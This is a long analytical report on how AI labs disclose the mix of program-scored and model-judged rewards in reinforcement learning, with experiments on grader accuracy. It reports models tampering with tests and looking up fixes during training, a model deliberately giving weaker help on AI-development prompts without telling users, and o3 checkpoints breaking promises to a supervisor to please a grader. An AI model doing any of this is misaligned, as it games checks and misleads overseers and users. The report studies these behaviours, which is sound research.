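OpenAI devotes two paragraphs to how it trained GPT-6 Astra. The first covers the data, which it calls diverse and filters partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it says that reasoning models learn through RL to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This describes the aim of the training but not how it was scored, and would be consistent with scoring entirely by programs or entirely by models.

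In the card's safety overview, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI therefore changed its grading in some way, but the phrase could refer to a stricter test, a retrained reward model or a new rubric.

The same overview is much more exact about tests. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports a measure of "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The mix of graders used in training matters for interpreting this measure. Without knowing the mix, outsiders can't tell whether training had more opportunity to reward exploiting gaps in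 unit tests or writing to impress a judge.

These sections have changed little since 2025, and the changes have not added information about rewards. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) listed the public internet, partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training data. The training section for GPT-6 Astra omits that list. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one entry for data and training and twelve for capability assessments.

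OpenAI also released the two gpt-oss models, whose weights can be downloaded, in August 2025. Their model card describes RL with methods similar to those used for o3, on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. It doesn't give the number of problems or how many each type of grader scored.

### OpenAI's summary for the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes information missing from the system card's training section. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, the highest of three size bands in each case.

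The summary has no field for rewards or graders, and its size bands are too wide to indicate anything about RL data. If DeepSeek-R1's 146,000 RL prompts averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 73 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of 10 trillion (calculated). OpenAI could add or remove a hundred such collections and would almost certainly report the same size band.

Some entries in the summary describe material that may have been used in RL. OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and also uses specialised models to produce examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. Experienced professionals created data that represents real knowledge work. An accountant's spreadsheet, for example, could serve as an answer to imitate, the reference for an RL task or the preferred answer in a preference pair, and the summary would list all three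 uses under the same heading.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they share one reward mix. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card, Mowshowitz found "no meaningful differences" between the card's summary of training and those in earlier cards.

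In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This description gives the sources of the data but not how the company scored the model's attempts. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and its *System Card* (2026) reports advances in coding, knowledge work and scientific reasoning. The models improved over this period, while the summary of their training stayed much the same.

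Anthropic says more about the effects of grading. The sections that Mowshowitz reviews include one on reward hacking during training and another on whether the model mentions graders in its reasoning. Such figures are easier to interpret alongside a reward mix, because the repair depends on which kind of grader the model exploits. Suppose a model exploits its grader in 1% of all attempts, and judges score a tenth of the attempts while tests score the rest. The rate is 10% on judged tasks if all the exploitation happens there, or about 1.1% on tested tasks if it all happens on those instead.

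The June card also reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the instructions its chat service gives the model, and it is working on a fix in training. That fix could involve adding more such conversations, writing a new rubric or retraining a reward model. Adding conversations would raise the model-judged share if a model scores them, but replacing one judge with another would not change it.

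### Task counts for MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft AI started RL from a model that had not been trained on worked reasoning examples, so the model had more to learn during RL than in most recipes. The team trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

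| Tasks | Number | Share of counted tasks (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | over 5 million | 90.0% | Program or judge model, with a known answer |
| Competitive programming | 160,000 | 2.9% | Test cases |
| Software engineering | 265,617 | 4.8% | Tests; possibly feedback from a model |
| Synthetic tool use | over 130,000 | 2.3% | Judge model and other graders |
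| Helpfulness and safety | not given | not known | Reward model, judge models and programs |
| Total counted | about 5.56 million | 100% | |

The total is about 38 times the number of RL prompts in DeepSeek-R1's table (calculated). Most of the difference comes from mathematics and science problems that Microsoft AI extracted from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competition archives.

A third of these problems were originally proofs, and 10.6% were multiple-choice questions. Models rewrote most of them as questions with a definite answer, which are easier to check. They rewrote each one three times, and the team dropped the problem if the versions didn't agree. The rewriting let the team use proof problems, which DeepSeek and MiniMax left out of their mathematics data.

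During training, the software extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, using either the algebra library SymPy or a judge model. The report doesn't give the share checked by each. A judge also helped select the data. When the team's strongest model rarely solved a problem, the judge compared that model's most common answer with the reference, with the two shown in random order. If the judge picked the model's answer, the team removed the problem because the reference was probably wrong.

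For software engineering, Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub. Filtering left 4.87 million with a linked description of the problem. An agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of those, and 745,452 had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. A last round of checks removed more tasks, for instance those with inconsistent test results, and left 265,617.

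Even the final count may differ from the number of tasks used in training. An agent later rated the environments for quality and rewrote unclear problem statements. The team also made new synthetic problems from environments that had failed the quality checks, but the report doesn't give the number of these problems. The counts also exclude human-made tool-use tasks.

### From 2% to 97%

The model-judged share of the counted tasks depends mainly on how Microsoft AI graded mathematics and science.

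| Tasks that a model judges | Number | Share of counted tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool use only | 130,000 | 2.3% |
| Tool use, and all mathematics and science | 5.13 million | 92.3% |
| The same, plus software engineering | 5.40 million | 97.1% |

The lowest figure is slightly too low, because the judge scored at least some mathematics and science answers. In synthetic tool use, a judge divides each task into smaller ones and grades them separately. The highest figure allows for a general remark that a model could give feedback on the second specialist's attempts, for example on how they interpreted the task, though the passage on software engineering mentions only tests as the source of the reward.

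Nearly all of this uncertainty concerns a judge that is given the correct answer, like the mathematics grader of Kimi k1.5, so the range is a poor measure of how much subjective judgment went into the training. The range also excludes the third specialist's training. If that stage had used a million prompts (an invented number) and models had judged them all, the lower end would rise from 2.3% to 17% (calculated).

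The model probably learned from far fewer problems than the pool contained. Microsoft AI typically sampled 128 attempts per problem and limited a batch to 12,000 attempts, enough for full sets of attempts at 93 problems. With 10,000 such updates, the model could learn from about 930,000 problems, less than a fifth of the mathematics, science and programming pool (calculated). The report gives the number of steps only as "many thousands", and the fraction would be larger if each step contained several updates.

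The software also discarded problems that were too easy or too hard. It sampled 16 attempts at each problem and continued to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 earned a positive reward. Stopping at 16 saves seven-eighths of the computation for generating answers to a rejected problem. The published counts don't reflect this filter.

### One reward formula for every domain

All three specialists used the same overall formula:

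R = R_task + w_lang · R_lang − w_len · R_len

R_task comes from the check or the judge. R_lang starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning. R_len is the fraction of the maximum length that the answer used, multiplied by the proportion of attempts that solved the problem. The weight w_lang was 0.5, and w_len was 0.25 until the last increase in maximum length, when the team removed the length penalty.

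An answer at half the maximum length loses 0.1 if 80% of attempts solve the problem, but only 0.0125 if 10% do (calculated). The model can therefore reason for longer on hard problems with little penalty. Programs calculate both adjustments, so programs influence even the rewards that come from a judge.

Microsoft AI used a monitoring model to flag suspicious attempts at software tasks for people to review. The model and the reviewers found that some attempts involved looking up the original fix online, searching for it in the project's history or tampering with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. The report doesn't describe the monitoring model as setting rewards. If it did set them, software engineering would count as partly model-judged.

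### Rewards for helpfulness and safety

Microsoft AI doesn't give the number of prompts for the third specialist, but it explains how it divided the scoring among several graders. A reward model trained only on human preferences takes all the answers to a prompt as input and scores the first from 1 to 5. The software then rotates the answers so that each is listed first once. An answer's reward is the probability that the reward model assigns to a score of 5. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, as in NVIDIA's circular comparisons for Nemotron 3 Nano, but each call processes all 16 answers instead of two.

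Microsoft AI uses judge models for qualities it wants to adjust quickly. For factual questions, a judge uses a reference answer to classify each response by correctness and confidence. Confident correct answers earn the most, confident errors earn the least, and declining to answer is neutral. For style, a judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points. Microsoft AI found that this coarse scale worked better than finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt because it was harder to exploit.

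Programs score whether answers follow instructions such as a ten-word limit. They also penalise answers whose length is outside a range preset for the prompt, because scoring by judges tended to make answers longer. The team found programmatic rewards less prone to hacking and less sensitive to repeated use of the same prompts.

If the safety judge finds a violation, Microsoft AI gives the response the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise. It chose this rule because adding all the scores together would have risked rewarding unsafe responses. In an audit of training attempts, 87.8% of the responses that broke the safety policy still received at least 3 from the reward model.

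For other prompts, the team ranked the rewards by importance. A less important reward counts only if all attempts at the prompt tie on the more important one. For example, a program might first check whether attempts meet a ten-word limit, with a reward model as the second grader. Only the program's result counts when some attempts meet the limit and others break it, but once they all meet it, only the reward model's score counts.

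The model-judged share can therefore change during training with the same prompts and the same graders. If each of G attempts independently passes the check with probability p, they all tie with probability

P(tie) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 attempts per group, the reward model would decide about 19% of groups at a pass rate of 90% and about 85% at a pass rate of 99% (calculated). Calculating the actual share would require a log of which reward was active for each group.

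### Combining the three specialists

Microsoft AI merged the specialists by fine-tuning one model on examples of their work. The report gives the exact mix for this stage.

| Specialist's work | Share of examples (printed) | Share of tokens (printed) |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Software engineering and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

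These are the only mixing ratios between the three areas in the report's account of post-training, and they apply to fine-tuning, not to RL rewards. The third specialist's judged skills make up a third of the examples but a fiftieth of the tokens, because the average science or programming example is about 26 times as long as the average helpfulness example (calculated).

The merged model then went through a short final RL stage to improve safety and style and to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Microsoft AI kept "a small proportion" of science and coding tasks in this stage, because reasoning on complex tasks otherwise slowly declined. Even a small proportion could have a large effect, because the training formula gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more than short ones. If science and coding supplied 10% of the attempts, at the average lengths in the fine-tuning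 data, they would supply about three-quarters of the tokens (calculated). Assuming that programs scored the science and coding tasks, models would have scored roughly 90% of the attempts but only about 25% of the tokens.

Microsoft AI's report is an exception among those from closed laboratories because it covers task counts and methods in as much detail as many reports on open-weight models. Like most of those reports, it does not state what share of the reward comes from checks and what share from models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 reports and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 report give more detail on the mix of tasks in RL itself.

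### Disclosure rules and the transparency index

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form that developers keep for the authorities, separate from the public summary. The form covers the main stages of training, the methods and key design choices, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. Developers could describe rewards under the last point, but the form has no separate entry for the type of grader, and they could mention human and automated feedback without giving proportions. The public doesn't normally see the completed form.

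California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, focuses on catastrophic risk. As enacted, it requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The law does not require developers to disclose how many RL tasks they used or what graded them.

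The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the researchers named training data as one of the areas where companies were most secretive. Each company's total covers many subjects, from data to the effects of its products, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the company has published anything about its reward mix.

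### Reasons for withholding figures

OpenAI cited the usual reasons, competition and the safety implications of large models, for leaving details of the dataset, computing power and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023.

Competition is the stronger reason for withholding reward mixes. Finding a good mix takes many expensive runs, and Microsoft AI repeatedly adjusted even its fine-tuning mixture against benchmarks and human evaluations. A published ratio would save a rival some of those experiments, but not all, because the best ratio depends on the starting model, the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the graders. Prime Intellect had to retune the mix for INTELLECT-3 during the run.

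Other companies' openness is weak evidence that disclosure does little harm. NVIDIA sells chips, Xiaomi sells phones and cars, and Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on having better models than their competitors, so publishing the same figures could harm them more.

Laboratories also worry about copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a combination of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement against people who extract a model's abilities through its outputs, with particular attention to protecting exact reasoning traces. Copying is a good reason to hide a model's reasoning, but hardly a reason to withhold the share of RL tasks that judges scored. A copier needs large numbers of the model's answers to train on, and publishing a figure such as 30% does not provide any.

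Details of training can also be sensitive for safety reasons. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help on prompts about building highly capable AI, such as the design of pretraining pipelines, without telling users. Anthropic later modified the restriction. Safety is a stronger reason for withholding detailed recipes than for withholding a single percentage. It is also some reason to withhold the exact wording of rubrics, because later models could be trained on that wording and learn to satisfy a judge without doing the task well.

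A company could reduce the commercial harm of disclosure by publishing a range, as the EU summary already allows for the amount of text. For example, it might state that models scored between a quarter and half of its RL tasks. Companies would need a common unit and a rule for hybrid rewards. Otherwise, two companies with identical training could report different ranges, and a company that ranks its rewards as Microsoft AI does could move from one range to another during a run.

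## Experiments on how the reward mix affects a model

Controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that even if a laboratory disclosed what share of its RL tasks models scored, readers could infer fairly little about the finished model from that figure alone. In these experiments, small models trained with the same share of model-judged rewards turned out very differently, depending on their training prompts and the mistakes their judge made.

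### Eight runs on 5,000 prompts each

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no post-training, in eight separate runs. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 steps of PPO, and only the source of the prompts and the grader varied. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, chat requests, or an equal mix of chat requests and one of the other two. The grader was a program, a small reference-based judge or a preference reward model.

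| Prompts | Grader | Model-judged share (calculated) | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 0% | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 100% | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Judge with reference | 100% | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
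| Many subjects | Reward model | 100% | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics and chat | Program for mathematics, reward model for chat | 50% | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 100% | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Many subjects and chat | Judge with reference, reward model for chat | 100% | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Chat | Reward model | 100% | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

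MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and the last two columns are chat benchmarks scored by a judge model.

Mathematics and programming scores barely depended on the prompts or the grader. The model trained only on chat scored 79.2 on MATH500, almost as much as the 79.8 of the model trained on mathematics and graded by a program. The mathematics-trained model had a larger lead on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3 against the chat-trained model's 11.7. Programming scores rose by about 24 points in both runs, although the mathematics prompts included almost no programming. RL may mostly have drawn out skills the base model already had, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise MATH500 to 76.4 and HumanEval to 83.5. Yin and colleagues attribute the mathematics gains to fewer reasoning errors as well as tidier answers.

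Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training on mathematics prompts with a program scoring the answers raised AlpacaEval 2 to 29.9, less than half the 61.2 reached by training on chat prompts with a reward model. Replacing the program with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points. On questions from many subjects, replacing the reference-based judge with the reward model added 12.7 points, perhaps because those answers can differ more in quality beyond the final result.

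Models did all the scoring in six of the eight runs, yet those runs' AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 34.3 to 61.2. The lowest score was closer to that of the program-only run than to the highest. The proportion of chat prompts predicts the scores better than the model-judged share does. With the reward model as the only grader, the score was 34.3 with the original mathematics prompts, 54.0 when half of them were replaced with chat prompts, and 61.2 when all of them were.

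The order of training also affected the scores. Yin and colleagues trained some models in two stages, one on mathematics scored by a program and one on chat scored by the reward model, so the model-judged share was 50% in either order. With mathematics first, the model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. With chat first, it scored 80.4 and 52.2. In the single-stage runs with two graders, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the other rewards. A different divisor could have changed how much each grader influenced training without changing the model-judged share.

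The pattern was the same in a model with 8 billion parameters. It also held when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the chat answers, but the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. Part of the measured lead therefore depended on the judge model, and the study had no human raters. The gains were also measured from an untrained starting point, whereas the AlpacaEval scores of Olmo 3's preference-tuned Instruct models fell during RL.

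### Graders that make random mistakes

Programs and judges both make errors, so a difference between two runs could come from the grader's accuracy instead of its type. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of accuracy separately by adding errors to a reliable grader. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they reversed all of a problem's test results, across every attempt at it, with a probability between 5% and 50%.

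At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean tests. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at error rates of 40% and above.

The advantage formula explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result for a problem turns each attempt's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

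E[A′] = (1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At an error rate of 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction on average. At 50%, the test results carry no information.

Errors that affect attempts individually lower scores more than errors that affect a whole group of attempts, because they change which attempts look better than others. At an error rate of 10%, the average best score was 86.4% when the results of individual attempts were reversed, 89.1% when the errors affected the whole group, and 90.0% without errors. Each average comes from only two to six runs.

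The team then removed the tests and had a judge model predict whether each one would pass.

| Grader | Model-judged share | Best score | Part of the clean gain (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 100% | 87.1% | 93% |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 100% | 70.4% | 53% |

The larger judge's result is much closer to the tests' result than to the smaller judge's. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising after the true score began to fall, and the true score was 65.2% at the end of training. Plesner and colleagues trained only one model with each judge, so the exact gap is uncertain. They also cite Zhu and Kang, who concluded in a March 2026 rebuttal of earlier work that noisy data harms this kind of training.

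The link between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the trained model is looser for rubric judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to twelve different judges. They measured each judge's agreement with three stronger reference models using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed with the references more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37 on the medical tasks, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok 4.20.

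In the clearest case, two judges with an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard medical tasks produced very different results. Training with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter models in the study, while Qwen3 8B, judging a copy of itself, left that copy worse than before training. Kimi K2 also judges its own answers, but Moonshot keeps training it as a critic during RL. F1 did help to identify very bad judges, as training with a judge that had an F1 of 0.54 left the smallest model well below its starting score.

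Cheap judges often did well. Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the references, cost $133.20. Models trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested. The team didn't train any model with Opus, which might have given a better result. But Opus cost nearly 300 times as much as Gemma, so a laboratory could cut its grading bill drastically with a cheaper judge and still grade as many tasks.

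### Which errors spread to new questions

The artificial errors in the Python experiment changed at random each time a problem came up, so the model had no lasting pattern to learn. Real judges, however, have persistent biases. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 experiments on which of these biases a model picks up. The models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

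When judges misjudged single answers, the effect was mostly limited to those questions. On the training questions, judges rewarded their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. When a judge tended to reject correct answers across a whole category, the effect spread much further. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Roman Empire. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of other former states that it had known before.

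| Grader for Llama 3.1 8B | Model-judged share | Score on new questions | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge shown the correct answer | 100% | 85.9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the answer | 100% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | 100% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting half of the answers | 100% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of the answers | 100% | 69.0 | 98% |

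The last three rows use the same judge with different thresholds for accepting an answer. Developers have a reason to raise the threshold because, at the default, the judge accepts so many wrong answers that the model never learns to abstain. The judge that was given the correct answer scored answers like the answer key.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance edited only the twelve verdicts by hand, using a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the known capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The twelve questions are 1.6% of the 750 in training (calculated), so a small part of the reward can determine how a model treats a whole category.

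When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

Preferences about form also spread to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer ones, which fits MiniMax's trouble with a judge that favoured length. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a related route, in which traits pass to a student through a judge's scores. The main experiment's design probably makes category-wide refusals unusually easy to learn, because the same three words are always available and always earn half the reward.

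### Accurate judges that models learn to exploit

The mathematics experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show that adding a judge can improve training, but also that an accurate judge can still be a bad grader if the model in training finds answers that the judge misgrades. The rule-based programs wrongly rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when the answers came from stronger models. Adding a small judge to recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3.

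The team then fine-tuned the judge to recognise correct answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the fraction of correct answers it recognised rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Yet the best model trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged only 55.6. The team found that fine-tuned judges were generally easier to exploit than off-the-shelf ones, despite being more accurate.

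Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers measures how often it errs on typical responses. RL pushes a model towards responses that earn high rewards, including any that the judge scores too highly, so a rare error can become common during training. Reward and performance similarly diverged with DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward. Random noise has no such pattern for a model to exploit, so the tolerance for 20% noise in the Python experiment is weak evidence that a judge with a 20% error rate would be safe to use.

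### Models that favour the grader's wishes

The reward mix might also matter for safety if it affects whether a model learns to do the task or to maximise its score. A model that maximises its score behaves well as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but its behaviour is harder to predict when the grader is wrong or there is no grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise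 to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader's preferences. Later checkpoints also increasingly chose the coding style the grader preferred over the one users or developers preferred, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed little over the run.

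Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the type of grader. OpenAI hasn't published o3's reward mix either, so the result can't be linked to tests or to judges. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the ordinary model. That comparison concerns rewarding bad behaviour, which a flawed judge could presumably do too.

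In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on an open model, using Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The title refers to RLVR, but a judge scored at least a fifth of Olmo 3's RL prompts. The results may differ because of the reward mix, the amount of RL or the models themselves. Ai2 has published its data and code, so someone could test the effect of the reward mix more directly by retraining Olmo 3 without the judged prompts and measuring both versions.

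Theoretical work suggests that the variety of the training is a possible cause. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if Sudoku is one task in a thousand, a habit that helps only with Sudoku gets little reinforcement, while working out what the grader rewards can help with every task.

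An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, since even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate in it if training is varied enough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the underlying selection effect with a simple simulated policy. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but a second trait correlated with quality also became more common. Reversing the correlation made the trait less common.

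The prediction about variety does not depend on whether programs or models give the rewards. ServiceNow trained on five domains with programs alone, so a mix can be varied without model judges. But developers often add model judges when they extend RL to chat, design or office work, so the model-judged share and the variety rise together. If such models sought reward more, comparing their published shares would not separate the effect of variety from the effect of model judging.

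### Grader accuracy and the scale of the evidence

The type of grader matters most at the extremes. If a developer reports that models scored none of the RL rewards, readers can rule out a judge model's preferences as a direct influence on those rewards. The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that gains in chat from that stage will also be smaller. A share of 30% allows no such conclusion, because the judge could be comparing formulas with an answer key or choosing the more pleasing of two essays.

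The better evidence suggests that a grader's accuracy matters more than whether it is a check or a model. When researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the grader, training with good judge models worked nearly as well as training with tests or an answer key, while weak or overly strict judges led to much worse results. But a single accuracy figure would not be enough, because the two rubric judges with equal agreement rates produced opposite results. It would be more useful for developers to report whether the judge sees a reference answer and how often people disagree with its verdicts late in training, broken down by type of task.

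All the experiments that varied the grader were tiny compared with commercial training. Each run in Yin and colleagues' eight-way comparison generated about 61,000 answers, fewer than MiMo-V2.6 produces in three training steps (calculated). A run took 20 to 27 GPU-hours, about a ten-thousandth of the GPU time used for MiniMax-M1's RL. Answers could be at most 3,072 tokens long, far below the average answer length in Olmo 3's training, and no task required an agent to work through many steps.

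Short runs probably understate the risk that a model will exploit its grader, since the model needs time to find the grader's weaknesses. Problems can also appear late in runs scored by tests, as when Xiaomi's coding run without a model grader collapsed. Larger laboratories can afford better judges, which should reduce exploitation, but NVIDIA found that its larger models exploited reward models more. To learn which effect is stronger, a laboratory would have to train the same large model at least twice, on the same tasks but with different graders.
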